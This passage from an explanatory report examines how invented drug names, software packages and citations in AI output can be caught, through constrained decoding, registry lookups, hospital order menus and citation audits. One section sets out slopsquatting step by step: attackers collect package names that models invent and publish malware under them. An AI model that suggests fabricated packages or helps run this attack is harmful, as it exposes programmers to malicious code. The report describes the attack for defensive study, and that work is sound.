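between the masked output and the distribution that keeps only valid results. The gap here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the example with A and B, *p* is 0.901 and the expression comes to about 2.3. It grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Ye and colleagues call the bias universal, but the theorem shows only that bad cases exist for every value of *p*. If invalid completions are equally common after every opening, masking does not distort the choice between openings at all.

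They also offer a correction. The software writes a draft with the mask on and scores it by multiplying together the total probability that the mask left at each step. It accepts the draft with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise starts again. If each opening in the example has one valid completion, a draft that starts with A scores 0.01 and one that starts with B scores 0.9. Of 1,000 drafts, the software would accept 9 of the 900 that start with A and 90 of the 100 that start with B, which restores the 91%. It therefore writes about ten drafts for each one it accepts. To limit this extra work, the method caps the number of attempts. If the software rejects them all, it writes a new batch and picks one draft at random, weighted by score.

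The correction would not help with "dimicillin". The drafts for dicloxacillin and dicyclomine both score 0.07 at the step after "di", so the split stays at 86% to 14%. More careful sampling from the permitted names would still produce a wrong name, because the list contains no correct one.

### Tests on the names in software

The clearest measurements of what a constraint achieves come from programming, where researchers can run the output to check whether it works. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) studies code that calls online services. Each service publishes a specification that lists its endpoints, the combinations of web address and request type that it accepts. An endpoint missing from the specification is either fabricated or misspelled, and the study counts both together. The team automatically turned the specifications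 into constraints and tested 24 open models on 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack.

On average, the models wrote nonexistent endpoints in 31% of cases without the constraint and in none with it. The average share of fully correct answers rose from 13% to 28%. Those two averages cover different sets of models, because several models produced no runnable code until the constraint forced them into the right format, but the constraint helped every model on these tasks. Code Llama 70B, the best open model without the constraint, went from 30% to 50% fully correct answers.

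On average, 28% of the constrained answers were correct. The other 72% failed even though none contained an invented endpoint or argument. Some did not run, and others used real endpoints or arguments that did not fit the task. A check only for whether each endpoint and argument existed would have passed them all.

The constraint had drawbacks too. On the main tasks, the share of code that ran fell from 92% to 81%, excluding models that had produced none. On 28 further tasks from real projects, average correctness rose, but it fell for 6 of 23 models, and the smallest version of Qwen2.5-Coder lost 82% of its correct answers. Generation was 67% to 76% slower. Maninger and colleagues used an unoptimised prototype and point to other software that applies constraints with almost no delay, so the slowdown is probably avoidable.

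The same study also tested putting documentation for the five endpoints that seemed most relevant into the prompt, without enforcing the list. Invented endpoints fell by 82% on the main tasks but by only 10% on the tasks from real projects. Models also began to add optional settings that the task did not need, apparently because the documentation mentioned them. This resembles the "keyword hallucination" that OpenAI warns about. Combining the documentation with the constraint gave the best single result, 67% correct with no invented endpoints, but it worsened the results of more models than the constraint alone did.

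A constraint can also fail to keep invented names out. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) built rules from the documentation of Python libraries (collections of ready-made code) and applied these rules to three small models on three sets of programming tasks. The table shows the share of answers that failed because of an invented library feature and the share that were correct, without and with the constraint.

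| Model | Tasks | Imaginary features | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | DS-1000 | 10.4% → 12.6% | 5.9% → 6.3% |
| Gemma2 2B | Odex | 5.4% → 4.8% | 23.5% → 20.8% |
| Gemma2 2B | BigCodeBench | 22.2% → 18.1% | 10.0% → 11.5% |
| Granite 3B | DS-1000 | 10.4% → 6.7% | 8.9% → 6.5% |
| Granite 3B | Odex | 8.9% → 8.2% | 18.0% → 18.6% |
| Granite 3B | BigCodeBench | 18.4% → 21.2% | 16.0% → 12.7% |
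| Qwen3 8B | DS-1000 | 6.7% → 6.6% | 34.2% → 29.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | Odex | 6.0% → 4.4% | 33.2% → 28.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | BigCodeBench | 7.6% → 8.2% | 40.9% → 38.5% |

With the constraint, models used nonexistent features more often in three of the nine comparisons and gave correct answers less often in six. The average request took 34.8 seconds, up from 22.3 without the constraint. In one case, an unconstrained model used a chart setting that didn't exist. With the constraint, it used only real settings but still drew the wrong chart.

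Some invented names get through because the rules apply only where the code mentions the library by its name or usual abbreviation. If a program imports a single tool and calls it directly, the rules do not treat the call as part of the library. An invented setting called "punctuation_pattern" escaped detection this way. The count of imaginary features also includes some errors that a list of names would not prevent, such as giving a real function the wrong type of data.

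Constraining drug names is also difficult in a clinical note, because a name can appear anywhere in a sentence and the software must first know where it begins, as it must for a lookup. The constraint is much easier to apply to a medication field, where every entry should be a drug.

Lists that omit valid names cause a different kind of harm, because they block correct output. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a constraint on generated TypeScript code that rejects some valid programs because it does not support every feature of the language. Six models solved more tasks without the constraint in almost every setting. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, solved 82.3% of one set of tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it. When the constraint blocked a valid continuation, the model sometimes produced unlikely text and kept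 writing until it reached the time or token limit.

In a separate experiment, the team varied how complete a set of grammar rules was. Complete rules raised the number of working programs by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete rules lowered the number by up to 97%. This suggests that stronger models gain less from a constraint because they make fewer of the errors it prevents, but can still perform much worse if the rules are wrong.

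A drug list that lacks a newly approved medicine is incomplete in the same sense. Every name on the list has an end, so the model would not keep generating text as it did in TypeScript. It would write the name of another drug on the list instead, and the constraint would have replaced a correct name with a wrong one.

Constrained decoding with even a complete list checks each term by itself, so it would not catch contradictions between entries. Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, describe this problem for cancer staging, where a code such as "T2 N0 M0" records the size and spread of a tumour. "N0" is a valid code meaning that the cancer has not reached nearby lymph nodes, but it contradicts a note that describes cancer in those nodes. Among artificial patient records that language models wrote without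 any checks, 20.1% had clinically invalid staging.

All of these tests needed access to the model's probabilities at every step, which is why Maninger and colleagues could not constrain GPT-4o. A hospital that buys a finished AI scribe also lacks this access, so it would have to ask the vendor to build in the constraint.

### Menus and search boxes in hospitals

Hospitals have limited prescribers to a fixed list of drug names through computerised order entry, in which they select a drug on a screen instead of writing its name by hand. The menu prevents invented names and most misspellings in the order itself. The total number of errors it prevents is much harder to establish, because hospitals rarely install a menu alone.

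*An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* examines a typical order-entry system, which an orthopaedic surgery unit adopted in May 2013. Prescribers chose drugs from a menu, but the software also required a dose, route and frequency for every prescription, and it warned about allergies, duplicate treatments, unusual doses and drug interactions. If errors fall after such a change, any of these features or the end of illegible handwriting could be responsible. Results for order entry as a whole are therefore weak evidence for the value of a fixed list.

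Menu failures are easier to see. A hospital's drug list is too long to scroll through, so users type the first few letters and choose from the matches. The search box uses the same kind of prefix tree as constrained decoding, and many drugs still match after two letters. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* notes that misspelled search terms can also lead to order-entry errors.

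In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee died after a nurse selected the wrong drug from a computerised list. The nurse had gone to fetch Versed, a sedative, for the patient, who was due to have a scan. The automated dispensing cabinet, a locked store that staff open through a screen, listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse typed "VE" and did not find the drug among the patient's medicines. She then used the cabinet's override function, which gives access to drugs not on the patient's profile, typed "VE" again and took the first match. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide.

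The cabinet offered only real drugs, so it worked as a vocabulary constraint. The name the nurse had in mind was not on the list in that form, and its first letters led to another drug that was on the list. This is the same forced substitution as in the toy example, with a person instead of a model.

Since 2019, ISMP has recommended that staff type at least the first five letters when they search a cabinet for a drug outside the patient's profile. Its 2024 article *Call to Action* explains that shorter entries such as "met" bring up several similar names and have led staff to select the wrong drug. In the Vanderbilt case, the rule would have required the nurse to type "verse", which matches no generic drug name. The nurse would have seen an empty list and had to find out why. The five-letter rule makes a wrong search more likely to fail visibly, as a "no match" answer does.

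The rule has several known limits:

- A user who misspells the name may find nothing.
- Some searches need spaces or symbols to reach five characters.
- Combination products and fluids can be hard to find.
- In an emergency, someone who forgets the rule may fail to find a drug that the patient needs at once.

Hospitals also have to configure the rule manually on cabinets from Omnicell, which began offering a minimum of up to five characters in 2019, and from BD Pyxis, which followed in 2022.

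Five letters are often too few to tell drug names apart. "Diclo" matches both the antibiotic dicloxacillin and the painkiller diclofenac. In a 2024 analysis cited by ISMP, Flynn, Mieure and Myers measured how many initial characters drug names share. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, have their first seven letters in common. In lists from real systems, the longest overlap between two names ranged from 4 to 29 characters and was most often 14. Among high-alert drugs, which are especially dangerous when misused, it ranged from 3 to 10 and was most often 6.

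ISMP therefore wants cabinets to respond to every keystroke and show a drug only once the letters typed match a single name. This would remove the choice between similar names but would not fully protect someone searching for a name that isn't on the list. For example, if a cabinet lists drugs by generic name, a nurse who types "ver" to find Versed might be shown only verapamil, a heart drug.

Another of ISMP's proposals deals with this better. For high-alert drugs, the cabinet would prompt the user to select the reason for the drug or confirm a relevant fact, such as that a patient about to receive a paralysing drug is on a ventilator. That prompt could have stopped the Vanderbilt nurse, because it checks whether the drug suits the patient's situation and would have appeared no matter how she had found the name.

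A shorter list also leaves fewer wrong names to choose from. Speech recognition for air traffic control is one example. Each flight identifies itself by a call sign, usually an airline's radio name and a number, and radar and flight plans show which aircraft are in a controller's sector. A recogniser can limit its output to those call signs instead of the thousands that exist. A misheard number is then less likely to produce another permitted call sign, although two similar ones in the same sector can still be confused. If the aircraft is missing from the list, the recogniser can only get it wrong or report no match.

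In medicine, the list of drugs a patient already takes could also serve as the fixed list for renewals, such as those in the Utah programme. A new drug would not be on that list, so a system limited to the listed names would replace it with an old one.

### Orders that the list cannot express

People, unlike a masked model, can leave the menu and type what they mean into a free-text box. Zhou, Mahoney and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Medication Orders are Entered through Free-text in EHRs?*, measured how often this happened with diabetes drugs. The study covered more than 2,000 outpatients in 2010, according to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: E-Medication Orders Frequently Unstructured*. Staff entered 9.3% of the orders as free text, and 17.4% of those contained misspellings. Urgent care clinics had the highest proportion of free text, at 49.4%.

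Together, the two rates mean that about 1.6% of all the orders were free text with a misspelling, even though the system had a menu to prevent this. The software also could not match free text to its drug list, so 92 warnings about drug interactions failed to appear. A constraint that people can bypass may therefore leave the hardest orders least protected. These figures are for one class of drug more than 15 years ago, and current rates may be quite different.

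Later research helps to explain why clinicians type when they could select from a list. Kandaswamy, Grimes and colleagues (2022), in *Free-text CPOE orders used as workaround for communicating medication information*, analysed 26,524 free-text orders that physicians at six US hospitals wrote in 2017. Of these, 42% contained information about medication, with the share ranging from 26% to 62% across the hospitals. Only 16% named a specific drug. More of the orders concerned stopping a drug (22%) than giving one (7%).

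In many of these cases the drug was on the list, but the structured form could not record the instructions for using it. One physician wanted a nurse to give a blood-pressure drug, check the patient's pressure an hour later, and give a second drug only if the reading was still above a certain level, but the form did not allow conditional orders. Kandaswamy and colleagues point out that pharmacists typically cannot see free-text orders and the software does not check them for allergies or interactions. They did not trace whether any of the orders led to an error.

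*Clinician Perceptions on the Use of Free-Text Communication Orders* reports interviews with eight physicians and eight nurses at one US teaching hospital, who gave similar reasons. Their main complaint was that structured ordering was slow and lacked functions they needed. Some also repeated a structured order in free text in case a colleague missed it, which is risky because the two versions can disagree. The article cites a review by Palchuk and colleagues of 2,914 electronic prescriptions with free-text fields, which found discrepancies in 16.1%.

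An AI scribe with a constrained medication field would face the same pressure. The doctor might describe a trial drug, a herbal product or a plan to start one medicine if another fails, and none of these may fit the field. A model that must fill it will enter the nearest permitted drug. If the model can also write unconstrained prose, the unlisted name may appear there and contradict the note's medication list. A "no match" entry that keeps the doctor's words and cannot become an order until a clinician resolves it would avoid both errors. It would also show the hospital which names and instructions its list lacks.

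## Looking each name up in a registry

Unlike constrained decoding, a registry lookup can run on notes from a hospital's off-the-shelf AI scribe. The software extracts names from the text, normalises their spelling, matches them against the registry and interprets each result. Each of these steps introduces its own errors, and many published figures on matching drug names cover only one or two of them.

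The usual US registry for drug names is RxNorm. The National Library of Medicine compiles it from 13 outside sources, adds its own standard names and updates it monthly. Each drug has an identifier, which links a brand such as Tylenol to its ingredient, acetaminophen (paracetamol). Guo, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A refined set of RxNorm drug names for enhancing unstructured data analysis*, counted 1,143,201 name strings in the July 2023 release. Almost a quarter were duplicates, and most of the others were longer versions of a name already on the list, such as "Acetaminophen 325 MG Oral Tablet". Removing these and some other unsuitable strings left about 102,000 names.

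### Extracting the names

The simplest way to find drug names in a text is to search it for every name on the list. Guo and colleagues did this with 18,000 abstracts of medical papers. They found 4,471 different names in 6,301 seconds with the full RxNorm list, and 3,065 in 1,910 seconds with a shortened list. They attribute the full list's extra names to false hits and to longer versions of names also found with the shortened list. They could not calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate, because nobody had marked which words in the abstracts were drugs.

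Searching text for listed names cannot catch a fabricated one, however accurate the search is. "Dimicillin" is not on the list, so the search skips it like any other unlisted word. To catch it, the software has to recognise a likely drug name from its form or the words around it, as in "take dimicillin twice a day". A medication field avoids this problem, as it does for a constraint, because anything entered there is meant to be a drug name.

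Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, used an extractor that recognises names in this way. They had three language models describe 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds, and a program called SciSpacy tagged the chemical, drug and medical terms in the descriptions. Their software then looked for each tagged term in DrugBank, another drug database, and calculated a score:

verification rate = (tagged terms found in DrugBank / all tagged terms) × 100

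If SciSpacy fails to tag an invented drug, that drug is missing from both counts, so a description containing it could still score 100. Cook and Masala acknowledge that tagging errors carry over into the lookup and that DrugBank may lack valid but uncommon terms, but they do not report how often either happens.

An extractor can also pick out too little of a name. *Standardizing adverse drug event reporting data*, from 2014, tested a program called MedEx on 200 drug names from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). MedEx gave 138 correct results, 7 wrong ones and 6 misses. But it reduced "ADONA (CARBAZOCROME SODIUM SULFONATE)", a drug from Italy and Japan that RxNorm does not cover, to "sodium". The lookup succeeded because sodium is in RxNorm. An invented "dimicillin sodium" could pass the lookup in the same way.

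### Normalising the spelling

Canada's database of suspected drug reactions lists acetylsalicylic acid (aspirin) under 149 names. Chalabianloo, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing adverse drug reaction data quality in Canada*, built software to match such names to RxNorm. It converts each name to lowercase, deletes strengths, dose forms, routes and manufacturers, and expands abbreviations such as "HCL". As the team added features, they recorded how many of the database's 46,585 distinct names the software matched.

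| Main addition | Names matched |
|---|---|
| Basic RxNorm lookup | 58.7% |
| Removal of doses and similar terms | 65.4% |
| Approximate matching for misspellings | 75.1% |
| Synonyms and vocabularies from outside the US | 82.3% |
| Fixes for unusual cases | 85.0% |
| French terms | 87.2% |
| Final adjustments and hand-written rules | 94.5% |

These names come from reports about products that patients took, so presumably nearly all of them refer to something real. The share of names left unmatched is therefore close to the false alarm rate of a check for invented drugs. The basic lookup left 41.3% of distinct names unmatched, and the final version left 5.5%. Part of the last improvement came from rules the team wrote for particular names in this database, so the software would probably match fewer names in other databases.

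Two experts with pharmacy backgrounds reviewed a sample of 101 names the software had matched and 99 it had not. They accepted 99 of the 101 matches. The reported specificity of 97.2% implies that about 29 of the 99 unmatched names did have a valid match. So even after nine rounds of improvement, an unmatched name was often a real drug in an unfamiliar form.

A language model can interpret some names that fixed rules cannot. *RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 22,624 medication strings from a US health survey. RxNorm's approximate matching found 85.3% of the correct drug codes, and 86.5% of the codes it assigned were correct. These figures rose to 96.4% and 96.9% when Gemini 2.0 Flash first listed the active ingredients in each string. The model handled truncated names such as "SULFAMET" and misspellings such as "BENZONATE" (for benzonatate, a cough medicine) better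 than approximate matching alone. Each name took about 3.7 seconds and cost $0.0002.

The same ability could hide a fabricated drug. RxMap prompts the model for the ingredients of whatever string it receives, and Mo and colleagues found that models often present a fake drug as another name for a real one. If the model returned "ampicillin" for "dimicillin", RxMap would find ampicillin in RxNorm and return a valid code. It would probably label the result low confidence, since it reserves higher levels for cases where the model's output agrees with RxNorm's own match. Korpela and colleagues did not test invented names.

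Abbreviations can mislead people too. The study's reference answers map "DIPHEN-ATROP" to diphenhydramine (an antihistamine) plus atropine, but it more likely means diphenoxylate and atropine, a common combination for diarrhoea.

### Exact and approximate matching

Exact matching accepts a name only if the normalised string is in the registry. Approximate matching also accepts a string that is close enough to an entry. Closeness is commonly measured by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. "Metfornin" is one edit from metformin, while "dimicillin" is three edits from both ampicillin and penicillin. With a limit of two edits, the software would link "metfornin" to metformin but would not link "dimicillin" to either drug. With a limit of three, it would accept "dimicillin" as a misspelling.

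RxNorm's approximate matching compares whole words or other pieces of text instead of letters. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pieces two names share divided by the number of distinct pieces across both. "Codeine phosphate" and "codeine" share one of two distinct words, so their word-level similarity is 0.5. This helps with extra words and changed word order, but a long name can score well because of its ordinary parts.

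Real names sometimes fail to match, and looser matching fixes only some of these failures. In *Aioli*, Parry, Pera and colleagues (2025) matched 94.1% of 59.7 million drug records in the FDA's database of adverse event reports to RxNorm and an extension covering drugs from other countries. When they counted each distinct combination of name, dose and other details once, the share fell to 80.3%, presumably because common entries match more easily than rare ones. In a sample of 122 records, seven had no match. One contained "cardiazem", one letter away from the brand name Cardizem. Another contained nimotuzumab, a real drug not marketed in the US or Europe. Approximate matching could fix the first, but the second needs a registry with wider coverage.

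Two reviewers judged 106 of the 115 matched records in the sample correct (92.2%). Five of the nine errors only added dose information that the report did not contain. Others were more serious, such as substituting regular insulin for the longer-acting isophane insulin.

Matching software of this kind is built to clean data, so its developers count a high match rate as success. Chalabianloo and colleagues accept RxNorm's best suggestion without further checks, which is reasonable for reports in which almost every name refers to a real product. In AI output, this can replace an invented name with a real one, as a vocabulary constraint can. A lookup meant to catch invented names should keep the original name and show the nearest match only as a suggestion.

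### Deciding what a result means

*Harmonizing self-reported and free text medication data* describes software that accepts a name with one clear match, holds a name with several possible matches for a pharmacist and a physician to review, and sends a name with no match to another matching algorithm. In AI output, the unmatched names most need a person's attention, and trying ever looser algorithms until one finds a match would let fabricated names through.

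Software can resolve more names on its own when the required confidence is lower. *Semi-automatic translation of medicine usage data (in Dutch, free-text)* reports on software that assigns ATC codes, which classify drugs by their use and chemistry. It coded 27–61% of the names automatically when the developers required 100% confidence, and 34–69% at 83%. With its suggestions, experts could resolve 84–97% without searching elsewhere. A language-model system in *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024) assigned detailed ATC codes with 72–73% accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 90% when the system left the least certain 30% of cases to people.

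The best figures come from WHODrug, an international dictionary of medicines. According to *WHODrug*, more than 2,300 companies, universities and regulators used it in 2019. Chalabianloo and colleagues cite an AI engine that automatically codes about 89% of the drug entries in WHO's global database of adverse reactions, with about 97% accuracy. But the test behind those figures excluded entries with no valid code in the dictionary, so it shows how well the engine recognises real drugs but not whether it would reject an invented one.

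Even an exact match may not show which drug a text refers to. Astafen is the antihistamine ketotifen in Turkey and paracetamol in South Korea, so a clinician who has confirmed that the name exists still needs to know where the patient bought the drug.

### Invented software packages

Looking up AI-written names is best documented for software packages. Programmers usually install Python packages from the PyPI registry and JavaScript packages from npm. The ordinary install command fails if a name is not in the registry, so a lookup there is mostly enough to tell whether the package exists. A lookup in RxNorm is less conclusive for drugs, because a medicine can exist without being listed there.

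In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models 39,969 programming questions each. About half came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. The models produced 199,840 answers in April 2026. Churilov extracted package names from install commands and import statements, the lines that load a package.

The lookup took place in November 2026, with several safeguards against false alarms:

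- Churilov queried each registry by two separate methods.
- A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.
- A timeout, a server error or a disagreement between the methods made the result "unknown", not "absent".
- If a package existed, its creation date had to be earlier than the model's answer. This was necessary because people had since registered 25 of the invented names.

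The two rounds required 14,821 requests, and each took less than an hour and a half. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models mentioned did not exist. Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates for every model.

| Model | Invented names, earlier versions | Invented names, corrected | Answers with an invented name, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
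| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per name and the lowest per answer. It gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. A buyer comparing models needs to know which rate a vendor quoted.

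The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The models' answers had not changed, so the whole difference came from errors in the check. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of flagged mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

- 189 were correct import names. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another inside a program, as with scikit-image, which programs import as "skimage".
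- 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model answered. The earlier versions had used lists saved in 2025, which lacked newer packages.
- 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, for example because they contained spaces.
- 11 were unknown, and one was a spelling variant of an existing package.

Drug lookups can produce errors that closely resemble the two largest ones. A list of generic names would flag a correct brand name, and an old list would flag a newly approved drug. Updating the list fixes only the second problem. Fixing the first requires a table that links different names for the same drug, as RxNorm does for brands and ingredients.

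The table Churilov used covers about 1,157 Python import names, so the corrected rates still include some false alarms from rarer names. The software may also have missed some invented names, because it did not extract names from several less common kinds of install command.

Import names may also have affected the results of *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Its checker flagged 179 of 823 package results as hallucinated, but only half of those names were missing from PyPI. The rest existed but had details that the checker rated as suspicious. The name "pil" accounted for 36 of the 179 flags. Programs import the widely used package Pillow as "PIL", so any of those flags that came from import statements were probably false alarms.

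Churilov's study repeats an earlier one by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on the same questions. In their 576,000 code samples, commercial models invented 5.2% of package names on average and open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Churilov concludes that the 2026 models invent names about as often as the better commercial models of 2024 and that the gap between open and commercial models has closed, though DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open model in the new test.

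The 2024 rates have not had the same corrections as the 2026 rates, so the comparison is uneven. By the older method, the 2026 models have rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which is no clear improvement on the earlier commercial average. The questions have also been public since January 2025. If the newer models trained on them, their rates on fresh questions could be higher.

### Crowded registries

All five models invented the same 104 package names. Of these, 54 are one edit away from a registered name, so many look like misspellings that approximate matching could correct. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 are within two edits of a registered name. Because most of these invented names have a match at that limit, a match is weak evidence that the name is a misspelling of that package.

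Two things produce this result. The registries are very large, with about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI, and each additional edit greatly increases the number of strings that count as close. For a ten-letter name, using only the 26 letters of the alphabet, the strings one edit away include:

- up to 10 with one letter deleted
- 250 with one letter changed
- 276 with one letter added

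That makes at most 536 strings one edit away, but more than 100,000 are two edits away. In a registry of millions of names, some of those strings are likely to belong to unrelated packages, especially because programmers tend to build names from the same few words.

The 102,000 drug names that Guo and colleagues kept are about one-fortieth of the number of names on npm, so a near match is less likely to arise by chance, and "metfornin" probably does mean metformin. But some drug names are similar because they share a stem. Prednisone and prednisolone, for example, are only two edits apart. A limit that works for most of the list may be too loose for names like these. A hospital could test this by running a set of invented names, such as those of Mo and colleagues, against its own drug list and counting how many match at each limit.

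### Why most flags can be wrong

Invented packages are common enough that a decent lookup mostly flags real problems, but invented drugs are probably much rarer in clinical notes. Take 100,000 drug mentions, of which 200 are fabricated, and a check that catches 99% of the fabricated names and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- It catches 198 of the 200 fabricated names and misses 2.
- It wrongly flags 998 of the 99,800 correct names.
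- It raises 1,196 flags in total, of which 198, or 16.6%, are right.

About five out of six flags are false alarms, although both error rates are only 1%. In general, if *p* is the share of names that are fabricated, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Catching more of the fabricated names barely raises the share of flags that are right. Even if the check caught all of them, the share would be 16.7%. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 66%, because there would be only about 100 false flags.

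A hospital's check may be less accurate than the one in this example. Parry and colleagues found no match for 5.9% of the drug records in the FDA's data. If a lookup wrongly flagged 5.9% of the correct names, it would raise about 5,900 false alarms, and only 3% of its flags would be right. AI-written notes probably have tidier spelling than the FDA reports, so the false-alarm rate should be lower, but it needs to be measured on the notes themselves.

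The same check would work well for software packages. If 4% of names are fabricated, as in Churilov's study, 100,000 mentions would include 4,000 fabricated ones. The check would catch 3,960 of them and raise 960 false alarms, so about 80% of its flags would be right.

### An audit of 97 million references

Medical papers show how a lookup can keep false alarms low when invented names are very rare. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, searched 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026 for references to studies that do not exist. The papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a record in the main US database of medical papers. The check went through several filters:

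1. The software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the paper. It kept only the mismatches.
2. It removed errors that came from the way it had read the paper's text.
3. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed mismatches that looked like formatting problems, such as a shortened title.
4. The software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, which together cover hundreds of millions of works.

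The team classified a reference as fabricated if it was in none of the four databases, and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the precision, the share of flagged references that were fabricated, at 91%. At that rate, the whole audit produced about 3,700 correct flags and 360 false ones, or roughly four false alarms per million references. A false alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 970,000 false flags, and nearly every flag would have been wrong.

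This audit used the language model only to narrow down the candidates and relied on databases for the final decision. Asking a model to make that decision can be much less reliable. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 detected many forged references but also flagged nearly half of the genuine ones. In the same report, CiteAudit, an open tool that compares references with web searches and databases, reached 97.2% accuracy and checked ten references in about two seconds.

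Topaz and colleagues did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that their system found, so the miss rate is unknown and could be large. Each filter that removes false alarms can also remove a fabricated reference, for example if the language model mistakes an invented title for a shortened one. The audit also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. The team says most of these pointed to websites, books and reports, but an invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it.

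A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) lists nine apparently invented references, with identifiers that lead nowhere, in a materials science paper outside the audit. In the article, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, says the letter lacks considerable detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls the fabricated references the "tip of the iceberg". He sees inaccurate or biased citations of real papers as the bigger problem, and those would pass an existence test.

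## Registries that contain invented names

A registry lookup is reliable only if the listed name refers to the thing the user means. References in medical papers show one way this can fail. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes invented titles and authors paired with the identifiers of real but unrelated papers. It also mentions an article on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Software that checked only whether an identifier exists would accept an invented reference with a real identifier. The *Lancet* audit caught such references because it also compared each one with the record.

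The assumption also fails if the registry has an entry for something invented. How easily that happens depends on who can add entries.

### Package registries

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. This makes possible an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting:

1. The attacker asks language models for code and collects the package names they invent.
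2. The attacker publishes malicious software under one of those names.
3. A programmer asks a model for code and gets the same name.
4. The programmer's install command finds the package, and the attacker's code runs.

A lookup just before the last step would show that the package exists. The attack is also cheap. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the five-model study would cost about $1,160 in model fees, and registering a name is free.

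Registries block attackers from using some invented names. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix that outsiders cannot publish under, and PyPI prohibits certain names. Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket, a security company, the PyPI and npm names from an early list of names that all five models invented. PyPI reported that outsiders could still register 41 of its names, and Socket found that 12 of the 18 npm names were still available.

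People occasionally register invented names. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models suggested them, 25 were in a registry about six months later. One had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so more of the 25 may have been malicious. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them.

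If Churilov had run the lookup in November without comparing creation dates, it would have accepted all 25 names. That is a miss rate of 1.1% of distinct names, so for now slopsquatting barely lowers the lookup's overall accuracy. But the miss rate doesn't measure the harm a single malicious package can do when many programmers install it.

A list of the names that all five models had invented was online by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which let Churilov test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. Churilov mainly compared these names with unpublished ones that exactly four of the models had invented, matched for length and frequency. People registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. Across the whole study, they registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of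 each group.

This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%. Few attackers may have seen the list, since the archive that held it had only 20 downloads.

The models suggested at least 23 package names previously used for malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. PyPI no longer has its 10 packages, but npm replaced its 13 with placeholders under the same names, so a lookup that treats every listed name as a real package would accept the placeholders. Churilov identified the 23 names through OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, and a pipeline could query it too.

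### Training a model against a registry

A false entry can do more damage when developers use the registry to train a model. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, trained two coding models to invent fewer packages. The method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a prompt and lists the packages that the code needs.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
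3. Training makes the listed names more likely and the unlisted ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
4. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a total with three parts:

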